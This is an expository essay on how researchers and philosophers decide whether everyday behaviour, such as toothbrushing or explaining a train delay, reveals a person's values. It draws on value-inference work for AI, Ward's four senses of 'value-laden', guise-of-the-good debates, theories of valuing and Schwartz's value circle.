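# Telling value-laden from value-neutral behaviour when inferring what people value

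## What it means for behaviour to be value-laden

Value inference means working out, from what a person does and says, which values matter to them in a given situation and how they rank those values. A value here is something a person treats as important in guiding and judging conduct, such as safety, freedom or honesty. AI researchers work on this because they want software that acts on people's behalf to respect what those people care about, though biographers and pollsters face much the same problem.

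Anyone inferring what people value from their behaviour has to decide which behaviour counts as evidence. A woman brushes her teeth before going to bed. A man arrives late for a meeting and explains that a signal failure held up his train. An observer could conclude that the woman values her health and that the man values punctuality, or at least his colleagues' good opinion. The observer could also conclude that brushing is simply what people do at night, and that the man was reporting a fact about the railway. Both interpretations can be right, because "value-laden" has at least four meanings and the two interpretations may rely on different ones.

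### From behaviour to a ranking of values

Both examples come from *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology. It starts from the observation that people share many values and differ mostly in how they rank them. Almost everyone cares about both freedom and safety, yet people disagree over mask mandates in a pandemic because some put freedom first and others safety. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to different values in a particular context. Someone who generally ranks freedom above safety, for example, may reverse the order while a dangerous virus is spreading.

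Liscio's dissertation divides value inference into three steps. The first, identification, determines which values are at stake in a decision. A list suited to a town's energy policy will differ from one suited to lockdown rules. The second, classification, finds the values behind a piece of text. The third, estimation, combines a person's choices with the values found in their words to produce a ranking. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier version of the framework, whose steps were identification, estimation and aggregation, where aggregation merges many people's rankings into one for the group. The dissertation makes classification a separate step and places aggregation after the inference.

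Observers infer what people value from behavioural data, which consist of the actions they record and the justifications people give for them. For example, in a survey that Dutch researchers ran in the spring of 2020, participants acted by choosing among ways of relaxing the COVID-19 restrictions, and they could justify each choice in writing. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation kill more people than the virus does. Another, who wanted to lift all restrictions for people with immunity, wrote that somebody had to keep the economy going.

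Liscio and colleagues point out that people asked directly to rank their values tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers that poorly match how they act. Actions alone usually do not reveal the ranking either. For example, a person might cast the same vote to reopen nursing homes out of concern for lonely residents or out of a belief that families have a right to visit.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) shows that the same answer can rest on different values. Participants answered open questions and also stated their own value priorities. The researchers removed the reasoning from each response, leaving only the answer, and found pairs of people whose answers nearly matched in meaning but whose stated priorities differed. For instance, two participants both supported holding media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but their justifications reflected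 different priorities. Because the researchers searched specifically for such pairs, the study doesn't show how often this happens.

Justifications can also mislead, because people can give reasons that didn't motivate their choices. But when a person's choices and justifications point to different values, Liscio gives priority to the justifications, based on the philosophical view that valuing something partly means giving it weight in deliberation.

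### A problem the experiments leave aside

All three steps depend on the assumption that the observed behaviour has something to do with values. Liscio discusses this assumption late in the dissertation, in a short passage on three difficulties of observing behaviour. First, a system must sense what people do, through means such as cameras, microphones and location tracking. It must then interpret the signals to identify the activity it has recorded and match each justification to an action. Last, it must tell value-laden behaviour from the rest. Liscio writes that people do not all agree on which actions and justifications are driven by values, and mentions toothbrushing and the train delay as examples. He concludes that AI agents ought to learn the difference with input from stakeholders, meaning the people whose values are at issue or who are affected by the result.

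Liscio states the problem only briefly, and offers no data on how much people disagree about such cases or on who would count toothbrushing as value-laden. The claim is plausible, but the dissertation does not test it.

The dissertation's experiments don't run into this difficulty either. Liscio explains that how to observe behaviour is a field of study in itself, so the dissertation starts from datasets that already contain value-laden choices and justifications. Two came from Dutch policy surveys, one about the pandemic and one about energy, and another was a collection of tweets that annotators had labelled with moral values. People had therefore already separated the value-laden behaviour from the rest. Someone who designs a survey about lifting a lockdown, for example, chooses a question on which values clash and asks people for their reasons. A recording of an ordinary day would have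 no such filter, and most of the behaviour in it would look more like toothbrushing than like a vote on nursing homes.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of conversations between people and a language model, instead settles the matter by definition. The researchers had a model read each conversation and list the values the user expressed. They told it to ignore requests for technical help or factual information, even on topics that touch on values, unless the user also voiced a value judgment. They also told it to ignore text the user had pasted in but not written, and to answer "none" when it saw no clear value. By this standard, the man's remark about the signal failure would almost certainly be labelled "none". The rule is practical and errs on the side of leaving things out, but it gives odd results in borderline cases. Under it, a person who asks a dozen factual questions about how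 to heat a house without burning gas has expressed no values.

At the opposite extreme, *Values, decision-making and empirical bioethics* assumes that virtually all human decision-making involves value judgements, because people have no reason to prefer one option to another unless they judge it better in some way. On this view, the toothbrush and train examples both count as value-laden, provided that the people concerned made a decision. The two works differ over the criterion rather than the facts of either example, since the earlier one requires an explicit statement and this one requires only a preference.

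### Four ways for a value to bear on a choice

Some of the confusion comes from the word "value". *Subconscious value influences on science* separates a descriptive sense, in which a value is whatever people in fact prize, from a normative sense, in which it is whatever deserves to be prized. Value inference uses the descriptive sense, so it might find that a person ranks wealth above friendship without judging whether anyone should.

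The word "value" can still refer to several kinds of thing. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science*, find four in the philosophy of science alone: standards for making a choice, factors that causally influence it, beliefs or attitudes about what is desirable, and the desirable things themselves. Health can be a value in any of these senses. It can be the standard by which a dentist judges a routine, a patient's belief that sound teeth matter, or the sound teeth themselves. Liscio defines values more narrowly, as the abstract motivations that drive opinions and actions, so the definition already links a person's values to what the person does.

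The philosopher Zina Ward argued in *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021) that values can justify a choice, motivate it, cause it or be affected by it, and that philosophers often fail to say which they mean. Liscio cites this article for the distinction between value-laden and other behaviour, but the article draws several distinctions, and an example may count as value-laden in one sense and not in another. Ward's later handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, explains the four senses more fully through a series of invented cases.

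Peter decides to become a vegetarian. Giving up meat will shrink his carbon footprint, spare animals some suffering and help him fit in with his vegetarian friends. All three considerations justify the decision, so it is value-laden in what Ward calls the rational sense. In this sense, the value must really count in favour of the choice, even if other considerations might outweigh it. But only the wish to fit in moves Peter, so in the motivational sense his choice is laden with the value of social acceptance and not with concern for the environment. The motive may be unconscious.

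The causal sense is looser. Keira's family wants a dog, and Keira, who is careful with money, lists the ten cheapest at the shelter. Her son Randall picks the cutest dog on the list. His choice is causally value-laden because Keira's frugality shaped it, even though frugality was not one of his reasons. Ward finds the same pattern in laboratories. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms, adopted a policy that encouraged researchers to collect and break down their data by sex. The agency's concern for gender equality shapes the choices of scientists who follow the policy, whether or not they share that concern or know where the guidance came from.

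Finally, a choice can be value-laden because it affects something valuable, which Ward calls the objectual sense. For example, city commissioners build pickleball courts in a park, and the courts revive old rivalries. Residents start quarrelling about the courts, then about other things. The decision damages community cohesion, which people value, so it is value-laden in this sense whatever the commissioners intended.

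Ward does not claim that the four senses are exhaustive or mutually exclusive, and Peter's vegetarianism is value-laden in all four. The boundary between motivating reasons and causes is also contested, because some philosophers hold that the reasons that motivate an action also cause it. If they are right, every motivated choice is also causally value-laden. Randall's case shows that the reverse does not hold. Elliott and Korf caution against conflating Ward's scheme with their own, because what a value is differs from what it does. The same belief about what is desirable may justify a choice in one setting and merely cause it in another.

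### From the laboratory to the bathroom

Ward wrote about scientists, and the chapter uses "value-laden" only for choices that involve non-epistemic values, such as health, equality or profit. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, are the ones scientists use to judge theories and evidence. The restriction matters to the debate because a scientist could perhaps settle a question using only the evidence and epistemic standards, so it is worth asking whether anything else influenced the answer.

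Evidence that brushing prevents tooth decay gives a reason to brush only to someone who would rather not have decayed teeth. When the rational sense of "value-laden" is applied to daily life rather than science, nearly every sensible act qualifies, because some good counts in its favour. The sense is still coherent, but it is little help in telling value-laden from value-neutral behaviour.

The train delay example is more like science, since the man can at least aim to get the facts right. But accuracy in a scientist looks much like honesty in a man explaining himself to his colleagues, and honesty belongs on any list of values one might want to infer. Someone studying everyday conduct will therefore have to drop or at least loosen the restriction to non-epistemic values, and will then count more behaviour as value-laden than Ward's usage allows.

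Ward writes about choices, but much everyday behaviour hardly involves one. A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers with little or no deliberation. A woman who brushes her teeth while thinking about tomorrow's meeting may be choosing nothing at that moment. To find a choice, we have to go back to when she took up the routine, or when her parents imposed it.

Ward's definitions still clearly classify the two examples once the stories contain enough detail. Suppose the woman learned to brush from parents who cared about her health, and now does it every night with nothing particular in mind. Suppose the man works in an office whose managers prize punctuality and expect latecomers to explain themselves. He explains the delay truthfully because he does not want to seem careless, and his colleagues, who had not thought about his absence, carry on as before. Ward discusses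 neither case, so the classifications below are applications of the definitions.

| Sense of "value-laden" | Brushing teeth | Explaining the train delay |
|---|---|---|
| A value justifies the act | Laden: her health counts in favour of brushing | Laden: honesty and courtesy count in favour of a truthful account |
| A value motivates the act | Neutral: routine carries her through it | Laden: he cares about his reputation |
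| Someone's possession of a value causes the act | Laden: her parents' concern for her health led to the habit | Laden: the managers' regard for punctuality created the custom |
| The act affects something people value | Laden: it protects her teeth | Neutral: nothing of importance changes |

Small changes to the stories change the verdicts. If the woman paid for an expensive root canal last year and now brushes because she cares about her teeth, her brushing becomes value-laden in the motivational sense, though her movements might look much the same on camera. If the man is instead a conductor who announces the delay because company rules require it, the company's wish to keep passengers informed has caused the announcement, but the conductor may be indifferent. Elliott and Korf similarly observe that in science an institution can set criteria for choice even if the individuals who apply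 them do not think that what the criteria promote is desirable.

The man's case also shows that an act can reflect values that its wording doesn't mention. His sentence mentions a signal and a train. A program that looks for values in text would find none in it, and that would be a fair description of the sentence, but his reason for speaking reflects what he cares about.

Two annotators who disagree about whether toothbrushing is value-laden may therefore agree entirely about the woman. One has noticed that health justifies what she does, and the other that she was not thinking about her health. Ward explains disputes among philosophers in the same way, where one author calls a scientific choice value-laden, another denies it, and both are right in the sense they have in mind. But people can also disagree about the facts, such as whether the woman was thinking about her teeth at all.

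### Choosing by the toss of a coin

Ward tests the four senses against one another by asking whether a person could avoid value-laden choices altogether by choosing at random. The question arises from a family of arguments that certain scientific choices must involve non-epistemic values. A typical one concerns how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a hypothesis. According to this argument, the evidence alone cannot determine the answer, so it must depend on how bad the scientist thinks a mistake would be.

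The philosopher P. D. Magnus gave the name "randomizer reply" to others' objection that a scientist can roll a die when the evidence leaves several options open. Those who raise the objection don't recommend dice as a research method, but they argue that if a scientist could choose without consulting any non-epistemic values, such values are not strictly necessary.

Magnus himself rejects the reply with an example about lunch, in which he cannot decide between two restaurants and flips a coin. His values do not influence how the coin lands, but they explain why he flipped it, since he wanted to eat at one of the two places and did not want to spend long deciding. A full answer to why he ended up in one restaurant and not the other would have to include those reasons too.

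According to Ward, which side is right depends on the sense of "value-laden". The randomizer reply fails in the objectual sense. If a weather model will guide evacuation orders, a decision that changes its predictions can cause or prevent deaths, whether a scientist made that decision by reasoning or by rolling a die.

The reply is much stronger against a claim about motives. A scientist who let the coin decide may have had no non-epistemic motive for choosing one option over the other. Ward holds that this is true even if non-epistemic values motivated the decision to use a coin.

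Magnus's rejoinder has more force in the causal sense, because values that led someone to toss a coin also indirectly influenced whatever the coin selected. The rejoinder fully succeeds only if the toss could not have come about without someone having non-epistemic values, and Ward leaves open whether that is true.

Ward thinks that the randomizer reply succeeds for the rational sense of "value-laden", but gives up justification, since a person who picks an option by lot has declined to defend it against the alternatives. Perhaps the decision to draw lots needs a justification in terms of values. Even then, someone would have to explain why a value-laden procedure makes its result value-laden, and Ward finds that nobody has yet done so.

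In the lunch example, the evidence about what Magnus values lies in how he chose and hardly at all in which restaurant came up. An observer who sees only that he ate at the first restaurant may conclude, without basis, that he prefers its food or ranks low prices above comfort. An observer who also sees the coin learns that he would accept either place and would rather eat than deliberate.

Habit raises the same question that Ward leaves open about coin tosses, and it matters more here because people follow routines far more often than they toss coins. Suppose someone once decided to brush every night to keep their teeth healthy, and now does it absent-mindedly. If the original reason carries over to each later brushing, thousands of them are value-laden in the same sense as the decision. Otherwise, only the decision was value-laden, and the later brushings are merely its effects. Anyone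 who builds a system to learn from daily behaviour has to answer this question one way or the other, even if only by default.

### The senses that bear on inference

The motivational sense should matter most to someone who wants to know what a particular person values. If Peter acted because he wanted to fit in, an observer who finds this out has learned something about him. Motives are not directly visible, so the framework involves asking people for justifications.

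In value inference, a justification is what a person says to show that an action was right or reasonable. This differs from Ward's rational sense, which concerns the values that really do support a choice, whether or not the person has ever thought of them. Animal welfare supports Peter's vegetarianism even if he is indifferent to animals, so an observer learns nothing about Peter from the fact that it does. If Peter says that he gave up meat for the sake of the animals, he may be describing his motive, or he may be naming a consideration he thinks is respectable. Either way he reveals something, if only which values he expects to matter to his listener, but his statement is weaker evidence of his motive than it appears to be.

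Causally value-laden behaviour is evidence of what a person values only when the value behind it is that person's own. An observer who knows about the list can infer from Randall's choice of dog that his mother is thrifty, but one who does not will attribute the thrift to Randall. The woman's brushing may likewise reflect her parents' values more than her own. This mistake is easy to make because a record of behaviour shows who acted but rarely who narrowed the options beforehand.

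An act's effects on things that other people value are the poorest guide to the actor's own values. The commissioners damaged their town's cohesion by building the courts, but an observer could not infer from the resulting feud that they cared little about cohesion. They may have valued it and hoped the courts would bring people together. Effects are evidence of an actor's values only if the actor foresaw them. If a consultant had warned the commissioners about the old rivalries and they had built the courts anyway, an observer could reasonably suspect that they valued recreation more than civic peace, or that they did not believe the consultant. The observer would have to ask them to find out which.

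## Whether every intentional action expresses a value

According to a long philosophical tradition, people do something on purpose only if they see some good in it. If that is true, observers may not need to sort purposeful behaviour into value-laden and value-neutral, because all of it involves an evaluation. The woman brushing her teeth would see something good in brushing, and the man with the late train would see something good in explaining himself, so both acts would be value-laden in the motivational sense.

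Philosophers call this thesis "the guise of the good", after a Latin phrase of Thomas Aquinas. In *Guise of the Good*, Sergio Tenenbaum (2013) describes it as the view that people in some way think that whatever they desire or pursue is good. The good need not be moral. A thief can see good in a full wallet, and a bored child can see good in making a loud noise. Some versions cover every state of mind that can move a person to act, but the version about intentional actions matters most for interpreting behaviour.

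### The argument and its two premises

The usual argument is short:

1. Anyone who acts intentionally acts for a reason.
2. Anyone who acts for a reason sees some good in the action.
3. Therefore, anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in the action.

The premise about reasons draws heavily on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. A man filling a kettle can answer that he wants tea. If his leg jerks when a doctor taps his knee, he can explain the jerk but can't give a purpose for it. Anscombe also thought that a questioner can keep asking what good something is until the answer mentions something intelligibly desirable, such as a warm drink on a cold morning.

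Joseph Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, argues for the premise about goodness. People who act intentionally do so because of what they believe about the action, and those beliefs guide it to the end. This distinguishes them from someone sliding on ice, who also knows what they are doing. Acting on such beliefs suggests that a person approves of the action as they understand it, and people approve only of what they take to have some value. Raz compares intention to fear. Believing there is danger is part of what makes a feeling fear, and an intention likewise includes a belief that the action is good in some way.

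For the conclusion to hold, someone who takes a third slice of cake while convinced that she ought to stop needs only to see some good in the cake. She can be wrong about that good, and she doesn't have to be thinking about it, just as Raz believed that his mother was 30 when he was born even though, he says, the thought had not crossed his mind for some twenty years.

People don't have to use the word "good" either. In one of his examples, a miner votes to keep a doomed colliery open and says he has no hope of success, just principles. He might well deny that his vote does any good, but he believes his principles require it, and that is enough for him to see value in it in the broad sense the argument needs.

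A harder case is Johnny, an adult who slaps the bathwater and explains that this is what fish do. The idea that his game has value puzzles him. Raz still thinks Johnny believes that it does, because pretending to be a fish is obviously fun and nothing else explains the slapping. But Raz also relies partly on the thesis in question, arguing that Johnny must see some good in what he does because he does it intentionally. Raz compares this to inferring that Johnny thinks his brother is unmarried because Johnny thinks his brother is a bachelor. The comparison works only if intention is as closely tied to a belief in some good as being a bachelor is to being unmarried, which critics deny.

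### Acts with no reason behind them

Kirwin (2023) notes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that Anscombe accepted "no particular reason" as an answer to the question "Why?". Sometimes this answer only means that the reason was too trivial to mention. But Raz argues that some intentional acts are done for no reason at all, such as running a hand through one's hair while talking or scratching idly at a tabletop.

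To explain these cases, he separates two things that people call intention. One is an intention a person can hold while doing something else, such as intending to fly to New York next week. The other is merely the control a person has over an intentional movement as it happens. Someone puzzling over a flaw in an argument may sip from a glass without ever having formed an intention to drink, even though the sip is no accident.

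A defender of the original premise could reply that such acts always belong to some larger plan. For example, people describing a friend's holiday say the word "went" on purpose while hardly noticing it, and their intention to tell the story explains why they say it. Raz rejects this reply because stroking one's hair usually isn't part of any plan. He therefore restricts the premise to acts done with the kind of intention that people could also have while doing something else. In *Reasons*, Raz defends a similarly weakened premise, on which automatically scratching one's head is intentional but isn't done with an intention.

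Raz does not think the exceptions damage the thesis. People barely attend to these acts, do not mind if they fail, and rarely accomplish anything by them beyond moving their bodies, so he regards them as only partly intentional. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of intention, but it helps an observer less, because a recording of somebody's day would contain many such movements, and the thesis no longer implies that any of them involved an evaluation.

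The premise must also be amended to account for side effects. Ignatius puts a bomb on a passenger plane to destroy incriminating documents, certain that everyone on board will die. Raz holds that he kills them intentionally, though he may see no reason to kill them and would have been as happy with an empty plane. The premise still holds if it requires only that Ignatius see a reason to destroy the documents, an act by which he knowingly kills the passengers. Similarly, someone inferring his values can conclude from the bombing that he cares about the documents and puts too little weight on the passengers' lives, but not that he sees anything good in their deaths.

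The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse raised a different problem in 1991 with what she called arational actions. People ruffle a child's hair out of affection, jump for joy, or destroy a picture of someone they hate. They do these things intentionally, but in her view they act because of the emotion, not because they believe the act serves a purpose. A father could ruffle his daughter's hair to let her know that he loves her, but usually he just does it because he feels tender towards her.

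Raz replies that people acting out of emotion have loosened their control over what they do, so their acts are less than fully intentional. This fits a man who kicks his broken-down car better than it fits the father, who may be calm. One could also reply that the gesture does have a point, because it expresses the feeling in a fitting way. That may be true of laying flowers at a grave, but it seems strained as an account of every time a father ruffles his child's hair.

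Even if Hursthouse is right, the father's gesture is good evidence that he cares about his daughter. It would be odd to call it value-neutral merely because he had no purpose in mind. The argument from reasons therefore does not cover some behaviour that reveals what a person cares about.

Habit is the most common reason for doubting that every intentional action expresses a value. The philosopher Bill Pollard describes habitual action as repeated, automatic and still under the agent's control. He argues that people acting from habit often do not act for reasons, although they do act rationally. In his view, philosophers have taken actions that follow deliberation as their only model and then read reasons into all other actions.

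Defenders of the guise of the good can answer that a larger intention often governs the habitual parts of an activity. A driver who signals without thinking usually still intends to get home. Raz adds that people monitor such sequences below the level of attention and can break off if they notice a clear reason to. This reply works well for signalling but is less certain for brushing one's teeth, where the whole routine may run without any such intention. Raz allows that he could find himself operating a cash machine without having noticed, in which case his movements might be intentional but he would not have intentionally withdrawn any money. A person can presumably finish a bedtime routine in the same way.

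### Doing something because it is bad

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya argues that even someone who acts for a reason need not see any good in the action. On his account, a person acts for a reason if they know what they are doing and can explain why, whether or not they believe that the explanation counts in the action's favour.

In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2009) trace disputes of this kind to a disagreement about what a reason is. Defenders of the guise of the good think that a reason concerns what is good about the thing a person wants. Many critics instead distinguish reasons that justify an action from reasons that explain why someone did it.

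Raz answers Setiya with the case of Jill, who kills Jim. She may have killed him because she was jealous, because a sudden rage overcame her, and because she wanted to inherit his money. These explanations can all be true, but only the wish to inherit gives something that attracted her, and so explains why she decided to act on a pull she could have resisted. Raz thinks Setiya can't distinguish this kind of explanation from the other two. Raz's point seems right about people who weigh up what to do, and it doesn't imply that Jill thought the killing was justified.

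Setiya also questions whether the thesis explains anything. Its defenders say that people can make sense of their own actions because they see good in them. Setiya replies that seeing an act as good is not enough to make it intelligible. In *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Paul Boswell responds that this objection has force only because defenders have said so little about what intelligibility involves. He is concerned with reasons in a demanding sense, in which a person must be able to answer the question "Why did you do that?". His character Freudian Dave kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. These explain his kneeling, but Dave has no answer to give, so in Boswell's sense he has no reason for it.

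J. David Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, attacks the thesis more directly. He complains that philosophers describe only earnest people and leave out those who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". He thinks the mistake begins with desire. Donald Davidson, for example, suggested that a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants it to taste better would naturally express that desire as a judgement that improving the taste is desirable. But young children want things long before they have any concept of a thing being worth wanting.

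A more careful defender could say that desiring something is simply a way of regarding it as good, rather than a judgement about its goodness, just as believing something means regarding it as true. Velleman replies that people also regard things as true, in a sense, when they fantasise. Belief differs from fantasy because it aims at getting the facts right, and people normally give up a belief when the evidence turns against it. He finds no similar aim in desire. People can wish for what they think impossible but can't desire it, so desire has to keep track of what is attainable, though not of whether it is worth attaining.

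If Velleman is right, people can want a thing while believing it to be worthless or bad, and even because they believe so. He credits Michael Stocker with this observation and finds such desires in playful, self-destructive and despairing moods. He imagines himself smashing crockery in despair after a profound disappointment. He does it because it seems utterly worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed good. He isn't trying to feel better, since that would strike him as one more ludicrous project.

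Velleman's other example is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe suggested that Satan might see good in evil because defying God keeps his will free. Velleman objects that a Satan who loves liberty is still pursuing something good and is therefore "a rather sappy Satan".

Raz discusses a man, Jamie, who claims to see nothing good in what he is doing. After a horrible accident outside his window, Jamie goes to look at the injured, though he could stay away and knows that the sight will sicken him and that he cannot help. Raz concludes that Jamie saw some good in looking, such as relief from the urge or a satisfaction he is ashamed of, and was not fully honest with himself about it. In a later paper, *The Guise of the Bad* (2016), Raz argues that acting under the guise of the bad, to the extent that it is possible at all, does not refute the thesis.

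The diagnosis of Jamie is believable, because people do give in to urges and then disown the pleasure. Velleman's despairing man is harder to explain this way, since relief is one of the things he has rejected. A defender can insist that he secretly wants relief, but if every denial counts as self-deception, no behaviour could show that the thesis is false. Raz instead accepts exceptions, including people who deliberately invert their values, and argues that we should expect them in a theory of action. This leaves the claim that people who act with a purpose normally see something good in what they do, which is plausible but no longer covers every intentional action.

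### Wanting and valuing

Other philosophers accept that people often see some good in what they do but deny that this amounts to valuing it. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson gave the example of a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. He may want this badly, but he does not value his opponent's injury. Watson distinguished what moves people from what they would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. The two often coincide, but people can act against their own values when they differ.

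Watson later admitted that he had conflated valuing something with judging it good, as Robbie Kubala reports in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017). People judge many things good that they don't care about. For instance, someone can be convinced that the Icelandic sagas are valuable without wanting to read them. If Watson's revision is right, a person's considered opinions about what is good are not a complete guide to what that person values either.

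Harry Frankfurt had drawn a similar line without relying on judgements about the good. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants to be free of it. The addict wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, yet he takes the drug despite struggling against the craving. Frankfurt held that because the addict sides with his desire to abstain, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own will makes him take the drug.

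Frankfurt contrasted the unwilling addict with one who craves the drug as strongly but does not care which of his desires prevails. If both take the drug, an economist who treats choices as evidence of preferences would record the same choice for each, even though only the unwilling addict has acted against something that matters to him.

The unwilling addict is not a clear counterexample to the guise of the good, because he probably sees some good in the dose, if only an end to the craving. He resembles Jamie at the window if he could have resisted, and otherwise is closer to Raz's kleptomaniac, who leaves a supermarket with a tin of gherkins and sees no reason to have taken it. But seeing good in the dose would not show that he values the drug or the state it puts him in.

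The rest of his behaviour may be more informative. He might delete his dealer's number, give his bank card to his sister or join the waiting list for a clinic, and he might be ashamed after a relapse. Behaviour can still be evidence of what a person values, but a single act, even one the person repeats every day, can suggest the wrong values.

David Lewis (1989) used the idea of desires about desires to explain valuing. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. Watson had already objected that such desires have no special authority, since they are only more desires. A snob may want to enjoy opera only to impress his neighbours, and it would be odd to conclude that he values opera and not their admiration.

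On Samuel Scheffler's account, valuing requires more than desire at any level. Scheffler (2024) holds that someone who values a thing normally believes it is valuable and is prone to various emotions about it, depending on how it fares. The person also tends to experience those emotions as deserved and to treat considerations about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do. In the 3:AM interview *Death Afterlife Justice and Value*, he explains that this rules out theories that treat valuing as simply a kind of desiring or believing.

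Valuing something differs from desiring it largely in the emotions involved. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea, so she will typically make some and feel an urge for it if she has to wait, but she need not think that a day without tea deserves sorrow. In the example Kubala uses to explain Scheffler's view, someone who values going to the opera is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance and thinks the disappointment fitting. A person who was merely embarrassed at having been moved by the music would not meet this condition for valuing opera.

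Kubala accepts most of this account but argues that people can value things without believing they are valuable. In one example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he gets caught up in the excitement, watches matches in pubs and learns about the German players. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and thinks his frustration is appropriate, but he still says no when someone asks him whether following football is worthwhile.

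A defender of Scheffler could say that Rafael values the atmosphere and not the sport. Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps watching football after the tournament. If he does, a defender can still say he has a hidden belief that football is valuable, but the only evidence for that belief would be the feelings and habits it is supposed to explain. Rafael's case is a strong objection to making belief a strict requirement, though Scheffler's word "normally" may allow for exceptions like his.

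Rafael's case also complicates Liscio's rule of trusting people's justifications over their choices when the two conflict. The rule fits the part of Scheffler's account that concerns reasons, but relying on Rafael's stated opinion of football would miss what he values. Choices can also mislead, since inferring the addict's values from his consumption would get them almost backwards.

### Three people brushing their teeth

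Maria, Tom and Ruth each brush their teeth for two minutes before bed. Maria does it from habit, Tom because he is afraid of the dentist, and Ruth because she thinks she has a duty to look after her body. Nobody could tell from a recording why each of them does it.

Maria is the difficult case for the guise of the good. On the original version of the thesis, she must see some good in brushing her teeth, perhaps a clean mouth. On the version Raz defends, she must see some good in it only if she brushes with an intention, even one as minor as getting ready for bed. If she notices what she has done only when she puts the brush back, the thesis may not apply to her. Pollard could say that she acts sensibly and under her own control but not for a reason.

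Applying the theories of valuing to Maria requires knowing more about her. For Watson, it matters whether brushing has a place in her idea of a good life; for Frankfurt, whether she is content to let the habit move her; and for Scheffler, how she reacts to missing a night. If she doesn't mind missing one, she probably does not value brushing. She could still value her health, since people don't stop valuing a thing when they aren't thinking about it, but that value may play no part in her brushing.

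Tom satisfies both premises of the argument, because he brushes to avoid the drill and sees good in avoiding it. An observer who wrote down "health" would be mistaken about his motive, since he might brush just as carefully if tooth decay were harmless but the drill still hurt. Theories of valuing differ over what the observer should write instead. If Tom thinks that a sensible person avoids pain, then on Watson's account avoiding pain can be one of Tom's values. If he thinks his fear is childish and wishes it didn't control what he does in the evenings, he resembles Frankfurt's addict, except that Tom's compulsion happens to be good for him.

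Levi Tenen distinguishes valuing something for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else, and notes that Scheffler's account concerns noninstrumental valuing. Kubala's test is that people who value a thing only as a means will give it up without a sense of loss once they can get the same benefits another way. Tom would throw away his toothbrush if he were offered a pill that prevents tooth decay, so he does not value brushing for its own sake. Whether he values freedom from pain or merely dreads the dentist depends on whether he treats avoiding pain as important in other decisions and thinks his dread appropriate.

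All the theories agree that Ruth values looking after her body. She sees good in brushing, believes that a decent life includes care of the body, and wants that belief to move her. She thinks it right to feel guilty when she neglects herself, and she gives weight to caring for her body when she decides what to eat and when to sleep. Ruth might take the pill too, since brushing is only one way of looking after her body. When she is exhausted, she might brush as absent-mindedly as Maria.

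If Maria brushes with some purpose in mind, all three may see some good in what they do, and the argument for the guise of the good succeeds for each of them. But the argument concerns what a person believes about a particular act, and a value has to affect the person's conduct or judgement beyond that act. To show that every intentional action expresses a value, the argument would need the further premise that anyone who sees some good in an act also holds a value that the act expresses. The unwilling addict sees relief in the dose but holds no such value, and Tom may see brushing only as a way to avoid the dentist.

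## Which everyday acts people link to their own values

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, asked people in Poland about ordinary activities, from ironing to gambling, and compared the answers with what the same people valued. They did this in two ways, because a value can matter to someone in general without mattering at a particular moment, as health may for Maria while she brushes her teeth. They call a value's general importance to a person a value trait, and its importance in what the person is doing at a given moment a value state.

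### Schwartz's circle

These studies rely on a theory that Shalom Schwartz, one of Skimina's co-authors, published in 1992. Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations, and he arranges them in a circle. The original version has ten values, in roughly this order: universalism (a concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition and benevolence, which sits next to universalism. A 2012 version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, for example by separating freedom of thought from freedom of action.

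Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single act can serve both. An act that promotes one value tends to frustrate those on the opposite side, because they conflict with it. For example, someone who gives up a steady job to sail round the world gains novelty and independence but loses security.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* describes two broad oppositions in the circle of values. Openness to change, which includes independent thought and the pursuit of pleasure, is opposed to conservation, which includes tradition, social order and safety. Self-transcendence, a concern for other people and for nature, is opposed to self-enhancement, the pursuit of wealth, status and dominance.

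Schwartz claims that a person can't promote opposing values, such as adventure and safety, in the same act. Someone may still prize both and act on them on different days. Researchers can test his claim by asking people what matters to them at particular moments.

### Acts chosen because they express values

In most earlier research, psychologists decided beforehand which behaviour was relevant. For each of the ten values, Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) chose behaviours they expected to express mainly that value. Psychologists call such behaviours value-expressive. Examples from later studies of the same kind include doing risky things for the thrill, celebrating religious holidays, and paying the full fare when one could get away with not paying.

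According to Skimina and colleagues, the behaviours that Bardi and Schwartz had chosen to represent each value were most closely related to that value, and were also related to the values next to it on the value circle. The links were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity.

Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms explain the difference. Most people visit a sick relative or meet a deadline because others expect it, however much they care about benevolence or achievement, but hardly anyone feels obliged to go skydiving. Where the pressure is strong, people with very different values behave alike, so how often they do something is weak evidence of what they value.

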